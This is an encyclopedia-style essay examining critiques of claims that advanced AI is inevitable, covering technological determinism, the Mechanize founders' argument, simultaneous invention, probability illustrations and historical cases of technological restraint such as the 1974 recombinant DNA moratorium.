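# Critiques of inevitability and default-outcome narratives about the future of AI

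## What the narratives say and what the words mean

Inevitability and default-outcome narratives are accounts of the future of artificial intelligence (AI) that start from a predicted outcome. In some, people will certainly build machines with human or greater abilities. In others, such machines will make life far better, or will destroy or disempower humanity unless people take unusual action. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed early versions between the 1950s and the 1990s, and AI company heads, investors and safety researchers now repeat them in essays and interviews. Historians of technology, sociologists, political theorists and journalists have criticised them for being wrong about how technology develops and for their effects on people who believe them.

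Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. Neither term has a precise boundary. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) say they are not defining AGI very precisely and use the term for machines that equal or beat people across "a range" of tasks. That is a lower bar than "most" tasks, so two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

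Superintelligence is the older idea. In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes the passage, including Good's estimate that the first such machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century.

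### Three narratives

An inevitability narrative is an account on which advanced AI will arrive whatever people decide. Effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement that wants AI development to go as fast as possible, supplies a compact specimen in its manifesto, which the journalist Garrison Lovely quotes in his newsletter Obsolete: "This engine cannot be stopped." The engine is "technocapital", and the movement traces its course to the second law of thermodynamics. (The start-up Mechanize has argued at more length for a similar conclusion.)

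The American inventor Ray Kurzweil described the good ending in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He thought it likely that superhuman intelligences would appear to ordinary people as "their transcendent servants", meeting their needs with a trivial portion of their powers. He reasoned that the new minds would derive from human ones and so carry on human civilisation. The passage describes no action that anyone must take for this to happen.

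Joshua Krook's 2025 scenario is one example of the bad ending. He expects a "slow and irrevocable decline" of human autonomy, in which people hand over decisions to AI systems until they lose control of society. Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) that nobody in this scenario ever challenges the machines.

All three are outcome-first narratives, which is a descriptive label rather than an established term. In each, the writer decides on the end state first and then interprets present events, such as a new data centre or a failed bill, as steps towards it. An ordinary forecast starts from present conditions and what people might do about them, so the predicted end state changes when those inputs change.

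The word "default" need not imply any of this. A default outcome is what one expects if a stated set of actors does nothing more than it does now, and many people who call catastrophe the default do so to prompt action. Problems arise when people leave out that condition. Jedlička cites a 2025 model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI systems improve themselves without human help, leading to runaway progress. The modellers acknowledge that they assume "no external disruptions" other than limited resources. They deserve credit for stating this large assumption, but a reader who remembers only the conclusion will miss it.

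### Four claims inside one word

"AGI is inevitable" can mean any of the following, and speakers often move between them without notice.

1. **Possibility.** Nothing in physics or in the nature of mind prevents a machine from matching human ability across most intellectual tasks.
2. **Eventual construction.** Sooner or later, someone will build one.
3. **Speed.** It will come soon, within years or a couple of decades.
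4. **Settled effects.** What it will do to society is already fixed.

Each of these claims needs its own support. Whether the machines are possible is a question for computer science and the philosophy of mind. Whether they will eventually be built depends on incentives and on whether states and firms can hold back from building what they could. How fast this happens depends on trends in computing and research, and the effects depend on laws, markets and politics as well as on the machines.

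Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, conflated what can be built with what gets built when he told the *New York Times* in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible." Lovely answers that technology comes from deliberate human choices, which people can shape and have shaped before. The historian Alex Roland, whose 2016 book *War and Technology* Jedlička draws on, says that an invention opens a door, but people still decide whether to walk through it. They make one choice when they invent a technology and another when they adopt it.

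Good's estimate shows that how soon a technology will arrive is a separate question from whether it is possible. The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, but that did not establish whether one could exist.

Saying that AGI is possible is even further from saying that its effects are settled. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist whom critics treat as a champion of inevitability, argued in 1993 that if superhuman intelligence can exist, people will create it. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Yet in the same paper he wrote that "we are the initiators", free to set the initial conditions so that events go less badly than they might. He compared this to starting an avalanche with a small push, and conceded that the right push might be hard to identify. Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would be built, and roughly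 when, without treating its effects as settled, so someone who grants only that AGI is possible has conceded far less than he did.

An event can be very likely without being inevitable. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of AGI by 2040 at 90 per cent if governments leave development alone and 40 per cent if the leading ones agree to halt it. AGI is then very likely under present policy but not inevitable, because a halt would lower its probability by 50 percentage points. If the figures were 99 and 98 per cent, the inevitability narrative would be close to right about arrival. The analyst could still think that, once AGI exists, most people have a 70 per cent chance of ending up better off under one set of laws and a 35 per cent chance under another. Arrival is inevitable when P(arrival | policy) stays near 1 for every policy available to the people concerned, and the effects are settled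 when P(outcome | arrival, policy) is the same for all of those policies.

Much of the disagreement is over what counts as "open to the people concerned". A halt that every state agreed to and kept would stop AGI. People who call AGI inevitable usually mean that such a halt is not an available option, which is a claim about politics and has little to do with the technology.

### Technological determinism

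Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and drives social change more than people steer it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe observed in 2015 that scholars mostly use the phrase to dismiss claims they reject. He proposed treating it as a family of claims that put more weight than their rivals do on technology's autonomy and its power to shape society. Autonomy here means that technology develops along a path nobody in particular chose. Someone can believe in technology's power to shape society without believing in its autonomy, for example by thinking that cars remade cities but that governments could have kept them out.

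Jedlička, citing Dafoe, distinguishes strong and weak forms of technological determinism. In the strong form, technology follows an internal logic and dictates social change. In the weak form, society also influences technology, but technical momentum has the larger role. Though critical of determinism, Jedlička grants that determinists draw attention to hard constraints, such as energy, that politics cannot remove.

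Dafoe's typology also includes the opposing school, the constructivists, who explain technologies by the interests and institutions of the people who make and use them. He argued that both schools may be right within limits, the most important being the scale of analysis. The history of a single product or firm is full of choices, but a pattern that none of the choosers intended may appear across centuries and many rival states.

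Dafoe explained such a pattern by competition, in a theory he called military–economic adaptationism. States and firms that adopt a more effective technology gain ground, and their rivals copy them or lose. Eventually all the survivors use it, including those who would have preferred a world without it. Vinge had made the same argument about AI in 1993, saying that even if every government were in deadly fear of superhuman machines, a law against them would only ensure that somebody else got them first. The argument is serious, but it has force only where competition is fierce and the technology confers a real advantage.

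This is different from fatalism. A fatalist about AI thinks the outcome will come whatever anyone does, so effort is wasted. On Dafoe's mechanism, the outcome comes about because generals and executives respond to their rivals, and it would change if enough of them responded differently. Physical determinism is a third idea, which holds that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. That would apply equally to a technology and to a treaty that bans it, so it gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. A person can accept physical determinism and reject technological determinism, or the reverse.

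### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini ask why some expect AGI to transform society at all, leaving aside whether it would help or harm people. These "transformationalists" include both company heads who promise abundance and researchers who fear extinction. "Skeptics" doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations, though they raise separate objections more than they share a position.

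Each side has a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists hold that the transformation is inevitable, while weak ones call it probable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, argued in 2009 that it requires present trends to continue and superintelligence to be technically feasible, and that both conditions are likely but not guaranteed. Weak skeptics make long-run predictions but expect slower change. Strong skeptics think such predictions are worthless, or at least a poor use of time. Fisher and Severini count among them the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who deliberately limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

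One of the three questions that divide the camps is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether anyone could recognise it there. The philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn argued in the 1980s that intelligence and consciousness were too poorly understood for anyone to build them. Their doubts matter less if AGI means matching human ability across tasks, because a machine that did so would qualify, and could upend an economy, whether or not it understood anything.

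Writers on AI differ in how much history they draw on and how far ahead they predict. Kurzweil extends his curve back to the origin of the universe, while Acemoglu looks ten years forward. Fisher and Severini say that researchers who work on the longest scales have no agreed method, and they partly blame academic historians and social scientists for refusing to engage. Bostrom tried to avoid the problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* by relying on surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini reply that people who answer a survey about AGI probably already take AGI seriously. In the more recent of the surveys, the response rate was 31 per cent, and about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. This is good reason to doubt that the respondents were representative. Fisher and Severini also suggest that older beliefs about inevitability entered Bostrom's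 argument through the survey answers. They call this likely but do not show it, and the sampling problems support it less strongly.

The last question is how the pace of technological progress will change. Fisher and Severini describe three worlds by comparing the growth of bottlenecks, or obstacles to innovation, with the growth of the innovations that overcome them. If bottlenecks grow faster, progress stagnates. If the two grow at the same rate, progress continues steadily. If innovations grow faster, each makes the next easier and progress keeps accelerating. In support of the slower worlds, they cite a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because progress can stay steady while output per researcher falls, as long as the number of researchers grows, and the dispute is about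 whether machines could serve as the extra researchers.

Past data will not easily settle the matter either. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose measurements Kurzweil used, holds that growth under competition follows the S-curve L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where L is the ceiling, k the speed and m the midpoint. Well before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator has little effect and the formula is almost exactly the exponential L·e^(k(t − m)), so an observer at that stage cannot tell which of the two curves they are on. S-curves are also an unreliable guide to the ceiling. Modis fitted one to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 per cent and still rising.

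They conclude that science cannot prove an answer to any of the three questions, and that transformationalists have the heaviest burden because they must be right on all three. This seems right for the strong form of transformationalism, which requires certainty on every point, but it is too severe on someone who only thinks AGI is likely within ten years. That view requires current methods to go far enough, but it doesn't require a law of history or endless exponential growth.

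### From Vinge to Kurzweil

The strong form developed around the Singularity, a term for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress beyond human prediction. In January 1983 Vinge wrote in *Omni* magazine that "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own", a passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. According to Fisher and Severini, he thought the event more certain than the process that would lead to it, which he called unpredictable and unimportant. By 1993 he was describing a process in which accelerating hardware leads to an intelligence explosion and competition keeps anyone from stopping it. Kurzweil instead argued for a law of accelerating progress, in which each technology levels off but makes the tools for the next, which then takes over. His main evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from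 across the twentieth century, in which speed per dollar doubled every three years at first and every year by the end. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubled every decade, which would give the twenty-first century some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, if each decade is counted at its closing rate. He went on to call the Singularity humanity's "destiny", and in a Science Friday interview about his 2024 book he kept to his date of 2045.

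Vinge heads this line of thinkers, but he fits the strong category less well than that suggests. His 1993 paper allowed that the Singularity might never happen, for instance if single neurons compute far more than most people suppose. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge 2007) went further and described an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody ever works out how to write the software. He still thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic future. By Fisher and Severini's own test, he was a weak transformationalist by 2007.

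### The critics' charge

Critics of these narratives make two accusations, often together. The first is that the narratives are false because people have choices about whether to build advanced AI and about what happens afterwards. Lovely's essay mainly makes this argument. The second is that the narratives lead to worse decisions, and could do so even where they are partly true. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that utopian and dystopian visions of AI share a sense of inevitability that can hide other possible futures and draw attention from present harms such as disinformation. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars of technology have long worried that determinism has an antidemocratic slant. Fisher and Severini fear that believing AGI is inevitable pushes states and companies to race for it, which helps bring it about.

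The two accusations need different evidence. To show that a narrative is false, a critic has to study technologies and the societies around them, asking whether anyone has held back from a tempting invention and whether the trend lines hold. To show that it does harm, the critic has to study the people who hear it and find out whether it makes their decisions worse. Proving one accusation doesn't settle the other. An experiment in which readers of an inevitability story lose interest in regulation wouldn't show whether AGI is coming. And suppose that someone will build AGI sooner or later, but that its effects depend heavily on law. A minister who hears "inevitable" and drops the work on liability rules has then made a bad decision because of a claim that was true but incomplete.

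## The argument that advanced AI will be built whatever anyone decides

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give a full defence of the inevitability narrative. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already settled the course of civilisation "to a first approximation", and that banning or obstructing a technology only postpones it. The three co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, after working at Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks trends in AI. Fortune reported that when Besiroglu announced the new company, the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called him a traitor.

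The founders predict autonomous agents that fully replace human workers, a more specific prediction than AGI. Many people hope instead for tools that only assist workers. The founders argue from four premises: inventions tend to occur to several people at about the same time, societies with no contact arrive at similar technologies, whoever adopts a much better technology earns a large reward, and whoever abstains falls behind.

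### Inventions that several people make at once

Barnett and colleagues argue that an invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist, whoever happens to make it. They cite inventions that different people made at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1937, Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other. For AI, Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

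The American technology writer Kevin Kelly, in the *Convergence* chapter of *What Technology Wants* (2010), collects much more evidence of this kind. The psychologist Dean Simonton compiled 1,546 cases and counted how many had two independent discoverers, how many had three, and so on. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern of rare chance events spread over many opportunities, which Kelly reads as a sign that who finds what is close to random. In 1974 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,718 American academic scientists. Some 46 per cent believed that others had anticipated their work once or twice, and another 16 per cent said three times or more. Adam Jaffe studied patent disputes over near-simultaneous inventions and found that in 45 per cent of them both parties could prove they had a working model within six months of each other. (Kelly and the Mechanize founders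 both use the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the same day in 1876. They disagree about who filed first, but the argument needs only the date.)

Jaffe's disputes can't show how common simultaneous invention is, because they arose only when two people claimed the same invention at about the same time. The Poisson pattern is also a problem for Kelly. If each possible invention has an average of μ independent finders in some period, the share with none is e^(−μ). If the average were one, for example, people would miss about 37 per cent of the possible inventions in that period. Over a longer period the average rises and the missing share shrinks, so the pattern is better evidence that inventions will be made eventually than that they will be made on schedule.

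The historical record also shows long gaps between when a technology seems to have become possible and when it appeared. *The Universal Tech Tree*, an Asterisk article about a database of more than 1,550 technologies, describes the hourglass as a surprising case. Craftsmen in the Middle East were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago, and water clocks are even older, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. By then Europeans had had mechanical clocks for a few decades.

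Kelly himself limits the claim to general ideas. He cites a history that lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, each with a different filament, wiring or base, and concludes that the electric bulb was inevitable but Edison's version was not. His best example, from the Second World War, suggests that isolated groups can reach the same knowledge and use it very differently. Six teams of physicists, kept apart by enmity or secrecy, each worked out the formula for the critical mass needed for a nuclear chain reaction. Four mostly ignored it as mere theory, two used it in their experiments, and one of those two built the bomb.

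### Isolated societies

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude from this that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, so certain technologies "must emerge at given developmental stages".

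To measure the convergence, Kelly worked with a statistician to compare the order in which 53 prehistoric inventions, catalogued by the archaeologist John Troeng, appeared in different parts of the world. The correlation was 0.93 (1.00 would mean an identical order) across Africa, western Eurasia and a third region combining east Asia and Australia, and fell to 0.85 when the Americas were added. These correlations are high, but Troeng's catalogue contains only inventions that people made independently in all three of the first regions, and people in the Americas made just 22 of the 53. The inventions that societies shared therefore tended to appear in the same order, but the correlations don't measure how many inventions societies share.

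Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, points out in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs and other Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but built no carts. (The title comes from John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born.) The Maya laid paved causeways, one of them more than sixty miles long, but travelled them on foot. Historians often say there were no carts because there were no draught animals. Drago answers that people can push carts, and that the Incas had llamas, which they used as pack animals.

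Mesoamericans had wheeled toys for centuries without building carts, partly because no neighbour had carts. Their example refutes the claim that particular technologies must emerge at particular stages, but it does less to undermine a forecast about AI. Drago similarly argues that societies without the competition that produces states found other ways to coordinate. Today's governments and AI companies, however, watch their rivals closely. The case for inevitability therefore depends much more on reward and rivalry than on whether past societies developed technologies in a fixed order.

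### Reward and rivalry

Barnett and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity in almost every kind of work, because a machine could in principle perform any task. They therefore expect any nation that declines AI to fall far behind. For a similar reason, they expect full automation to beat AI that only assists workers. A cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

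Dafoe's military–economic adaptationism, the theory that rivals must copy a more effective technology or lose, would explain why advanced AI gets built whatever anyone decides. With this theory, the argument no longer depends on there being only one efficient solution, as long as adopting the technology is much better than doing without it. The argument can still fail if the advantage arrives slowly or if the rivals find a way to restrain one another.

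Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is the long-run version of this argument. It holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A war that destroyed industrial civilisation would end development in this sense, but a permanent ban on superintelligence alone would let other research continue, so the conjecture implies that such a ban must eventually fail. A critic who believes such a ban could last would need to dispute that implication, and can do so because Bostrom did not offer a proof. He also did not specify when capabilities would arrive or in what order. He has argued for differential technological development, or speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which would be pointless if the order were fixed.

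### Ten builders and one supplier

People often shorten this argument to "if we don't build it, someone else will". Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups each have a 20 per cent chance of building AGI within ten years, independently of the others. Each group will probably fail, but the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89 per cent.

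Multiplying the ten groups' chances of failure is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that all ten groups buy their chips from one supplier, and that there is an even chance that governments will cut off all ten. Each group's overall chance of success is still 20 per cent if it is 40 per cent with the chips and zero without them. The chance that at least one group succeeds is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^10), or about 50 per cent. A law or treaty that covered all ten would work in the same way.

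Real barriers are imperfect. Suppose supply is equally likely to be open or closed, and each of ten groups has a 38 per cent chance of success if it is open and a 2 per cent chance if it is closed. Each group's average chance is still 20 per cent, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.62^10) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.98^10), or about 59 per cent.

| What links the ten groups (invented figures; each has a 20 per cent chance in every row) | Chance that at least one succeeds |
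|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% |
| One supplier, with an even chance of a leaky cut-off | 59% |
| One supplier, with an even chance of a complete cut-off | 50% |
| All succeed or all fail together | 20% |

A defender of inevitability can reply that ten years is a short time. With the leaky cut-off, the chance that someone succeeds in a given decade is about 18 per cent. At that rate, the chance that someone succeeds within fifty years is about 64 per cent. This agrees with Barnett and colleagues, who accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology but doubt that they can forgo it. Still, the same cut-off would more likely than not hold for thirty years, and a great deal can change in that time.

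The GPT-4 example suggests that computing power could be a shared point of control for AI, because on the founders' own account nobody could have trained such a model until enough computing power existed. Two of their examples of failed control involve things that people could copy: designs for industrial machines, which smugglers took out of Britain, and encryption software, which spread over the internet in the 1990s. A trained AI model is also a file that people can copy, but the chips used to train it are not, so controls on chips would work better against training new models than against spreading existing ones.

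### Substitutes

Societies have turned down technologies before, but Barnett and colleagues argue that this is easy when a substitute does nearly the same job at nearly the same price. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal, gas and dams, but nothing else does what nuclear weapons do, and many countries built them. They admit that human cloning fits the rule less well, but reply that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

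Drago thinks they changed their claim halfway through. At first they say technologies appear almost spontaneously once the prerequisites exist, and later they say this only of technologies with an overwhelming advantage. He calls the position unfalsifiable because its defenders can always say that a technology people did without can't have been decisive.

He is partly right. An observer could have predicted that cloning would be slow to pay off, so that defence isn't simply an excuse made up afterwards. But Barnett and colleagues give no date by which continued abstention would count against them, and no way to measure a technology's advantage before seeing whether people adopt it. With both, someone could test their hypothesis by ranking technologies by expected advantage and checking whether any near the top went unused over a fixed period.

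Drago's best counterexample is renewable energy. For a long time fossil fuels had no good substitute. Governments and investors funded renewables while they were still uneconomic, and costs fell as producers gained experience, until renewables could compete. Barnett and colleagues could reply that this fits their rule because a substitute came first, but people created that substitute on purpose. If what people choose to fund partly determines whether a technology has a substitute, the rule no longer shows that the outcome was beyond their control.

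Drago hopes to repeat this with AI, by building tools that make workers more productive early enough to compete with agents that replace them. His case is weaker here, because a buyer can get electricity from either a solar panel or a coal plant, but an employer who wants a thousand rooms cleaned with nobody present can't get that from a better vacuum cleaner. Drago says he can't guarantee that his approach will work, and he worries that the opportunity may close once automation has taken the incomes people would have spent on such tools.

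### Single events

Another objection is that a great deal can depend on one person. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false, and Drago credits him with stopping a nuclear war. In *Human agency at stake*, the blogger senyakk discusses a colleague's similar criticism of the Mechanize essay. The colleague argued that influence on history follows a power law, with a few people and moments accounting for most of it, and that small differences at those moments make technological histories diverge.

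Petrov's decision may have mattered more than almost any other in the century, but it's poor evidence that technologies diverge, because it concerned the use of missiles both sides already had. Had he decided otherwise, the most likely effect on AI would have come through Bostrom's condition, since a nuclear war might have stopped technological development altogether. A process can also be sensitive to small events and still have a predictable overall result. Kelly's example is water, which freezes if it gets cold enough, although nobody can predict the shape of a single snowflake. To show that history is different, the colleague would need cases where a chance event permanently kept a useful technology from everyone, and those are much harder to find than cases of delay.

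The Mechanize founders make the opposite mistake. They show that technologies would often have been invented by someone else if not by their actual inventors, and then write as if the whole future depended just as little on who was involved.

### What stays open if arrival is certain

Even someone who accepts that advanced AI will arrive can ask when it will come, what will come before it, what form it will take and who will own it.

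Cornelius Drebbel built the first navigable submarine in 1620, but navies did not use submarines in combat until almost two centuries later. Senyakk treats this as evidence of convergence because the submarine eventually succeeded, but it is equally good evidence that timing can vary by generations. Kelly accepts an estimate of a shorter delay, that without Albert Einstein other physicists would have needed at least ten more years to reach relativity. Even a ten-year error in predicting when advanced AI will arrive would be large for a government that has yet to write its AI laws.

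Drago believes that people have already changed the timing of AI. He points to Google's decision to publish its transformer design, which modern language models use, and to the donors who funded OpenAI as a non-profit. He says such choices have brought general intelligence decades closer, but he does not support this with an estimate of how soon others would have done the same things. The record of simultaneous invention suggests that the wait would often have been short.

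Prerequisites limit the order in which technologies can be invented but don't fully determine it. In the Asterisk database they form a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from each technology to those it made possible and never form a loop. If five new technologies each needed only the microchip, engineers could develop them in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 different orders. Drago gives the example of computer security, where he sees no reason why tools for attack must come before tools for defence. Kelly's correlations suggest more regularity than prerequisites alone require. But they describe tens of thousands of years of prehistory, and a security agency can't use them to predict whether defences will be ready two years before or after the attacks.

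Design and ownership are even more open to choice. Senyakk accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that the important choices are how far it goes, how fast, and for whose benefit, all of which depend on who owns the machines. Barnett's own writing partly supports this. Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett guessed that wages had a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence level within twenty years and a 2 in 3 chance within a hundred. Mechanize has since argued that taxes, investments and charity would spread the gains widely. Drago doubts that governments would stay generous to people whose work they no longer needed. This disagreement is about politics, and the histories of aluminium smelting and the telephone will not settle it.

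In a post on X on 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote, "Superintelligence is arriving," and said that what people do over the next year will greatly affect what follows. He also criticized as "lazy thinking" the AI industry's view that superintelligence "is inevitable and the only problem to solve is how to do it safely" (Raj, *Superintelligence is arriving*, 2026). According to TheWrap, Wang said that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". The next day he wrote, "What I *am* saying is this path is not inevitable," and added that leaders matter more than ever (ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026).

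Wang calls the assumption of inevitability lazy but also says that superintelligence is on its way, which can seem contradictory. The two statements are consistent if he is criticizing the whole sentence, including the idea that safety is the only problem left. He does not propose that anyone refrain from building superintelligence. He does mention a call by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Such an allocation could affect both when superintelligence arrives and what form it takes.

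As evidence that it is close, he cited a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, by an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's Claude model. Raj notes that mathematicians were still checking the proof. Wang reasons that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than such a proof, so models will be able to automate it. But he also lists experimentation and practical know-how among the things models still lack, and AI research needs both.

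Nearly a year earlier, O'Sullivan (2025) criticised technology leaders in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* for claiming that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep humanity safe from it. Wang rejects the first claim, at least in words. He is closer to the second, because in his follow-up post he places his hope in the industry's leaders and praises his own company for delaying a model.

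### "It would happen anyway" as an excuse

Drago also thinks people in the industry use claims of inevitability to escape blame, and he compares "the incentives made me do it" to "I was just following orders".

The Mechanize founders argue that full automation would be good because it would bring abundance and medical cures to billions of people, so they don't think their work needs an excuse. They also say that the real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to begin it. But anyone who hastens automation changes when it happens, so they can't claim that their work makes no difference. They deserve some credit if an earlier arrival is better, or some blame if it leaves too little time to prepare.

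Other people do use the excuse, and it is partly right. In the example of ten hypothetical, independent groups, if one gives up, the chance that somebody builds AGI falls from 89 per cent to 1 − 0.8^9, or about 87 per cent. Each group can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would change little, but if all ten withdrew, the chance would fall to zero. Even a drop of almost three percentage points is not trivial when the event could affect everyone alive.

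People can also be responsible for an action even if it made no difference to the outcome. A burglar is not innocent because the gang had another burglar ready. Replaceability matters more to someone deciding where to work. A careful engineer may reasonably stay at a company if the likely replacement would be reckless, but this requires evidence about the replacement. Drago suggests that the best researchers are hard to replace. By his account, Meta offered one of them a billion dollars and reportedly had to add another half billion. The offer is only partial evidence, because a company might pay that much to be first even if its rivals would catch up a few months later.

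The excuse that someone else would build advanced AI anyway is most convincing from a single engineer or company and least convincing from a government that can act on all of them at once. In the example with one chip supplier and a complete cut-off, a company that withdraws lowers the overall chance of advanced AI being built by about 0.2 percentage points. The governments that control the supplier decide whether that chance is 99 per cent or zero, so they can't say someone else would have decided in their place.

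## Technologies that were stopped, delayed or redirected

The Mechanize founders doubt that governments can permanently go without a useful technology. Their view can be tested against history, because scientists, companies and states have sometimes held back from technologies they could have built. This is called technological restraint, which means deliberately stopping, delaying, limiting or redirecting a technology that could be pursued.

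### What counts as restraint

A case counts against inevitability if the technology was feasible, somebody wanted it, and a decision held it back. Many well-known delays fail one of these tests. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes the delay of penicillin in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans. Grace reasonably takes the delay as a sign that economic forces are weaker than people assume, but it isn't a case of restraint, because nobody decided against penicillin.

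Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collected dozens of examples in *Paths Untaken* (2022), but some of them fail too. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. DARPA chose to end the programme, but nobody at the time knew how to build such machines.

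AI Impacts uses a stricter definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for actors who could expect substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. This would exclude a government that drops a bomb programme to keep an ally. The definition suits the project's question of when ethical concerns can overcome large incentives. But it leaves out developers who hold back to protect themselves, an important possibility for AI because a company that lost control of a dangerous system could be among the victims. Grace argues that if a kind of AI would be ruinous for its own makers, they have no reason to build it. She adds that they might still build it if they were wrong about the danger, or if the harm would come late enough for them not to care.

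### Forgotten technologies

People remember the weapons that were built and the treaties that failed better than the proposals that nobody carried out, and Maas thinks this makes them underestimate how often restraint happens. One such proposal was Edward Teller's Cold War plan for a 10-gigaton nuclear weapon, with some 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, which was never built. Maas also argues that when a state turns down a powerful technology because of its risks, later observers often wrongly assume that it could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

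Suppose, using invented numbers, that states could have built 50 tempting technologies, and that they built 40 and rejected 10, or 20 per cent. If people remember 38 of the 40 built technologies but only 3 of the 10 rejected ones, they will think states rejected 3 in 41, or about 7 per cent.

The bias can also make restraint look more common than it was. If five of those ten technologies would never have worked, states turned down only five of 45 workable ones, or about 11 per cent. Researchers looking for restraint will tend to count such cases. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car in early twentieth-century America to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring, but the limits of early batteries are at least as plausible an explanation. Maas has said that many of the roughly 160 candidate cases on his longer list need much more investigation. Even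 a perfect list of that kind couldn't show how common restraint is, because it leaves out the tempting technologies that people went on to build.

In his newsletter essay *No True Scotland*, Maas argues for considering evidence from premodern societies too, though he grants that it is fair to learn more from recent ones. The cases below all date from roughly the past sixty years, when decision-makers faced organised science, global markets and rival states.

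### Scientists who held back their own research

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers have joined together from different organisms. In July 1974, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or DNA from viruses that cause cancer in animals. Some of the signatories were giving up a head start in a field they had helped create. The pause lasted about seven months, and laboratories seem to have respected it. In February 1975, scientists at the Asilomar conference in California replaced it with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and prohibited a few. Regulators later relaxed the rules as the feared accidents did not happen.

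The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, which Paul Berg's group called for, showed that competing researchers can stop together without a treaty. But the group wanted time to work out how to continue safely, and genetic engineering was an industry within a few years. The moratorium is therefore better evidence that people can delay a valuable technology than that they can give one up. It also had unusual advantages, since there were few researchers and they depended on a small number of public funders.

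Restraint has lasted longer on heritable human genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations inherit. Many countries prohibit it, and in 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to go ahead before scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke this norm, and in November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with the gene-editing tool CRISPR to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

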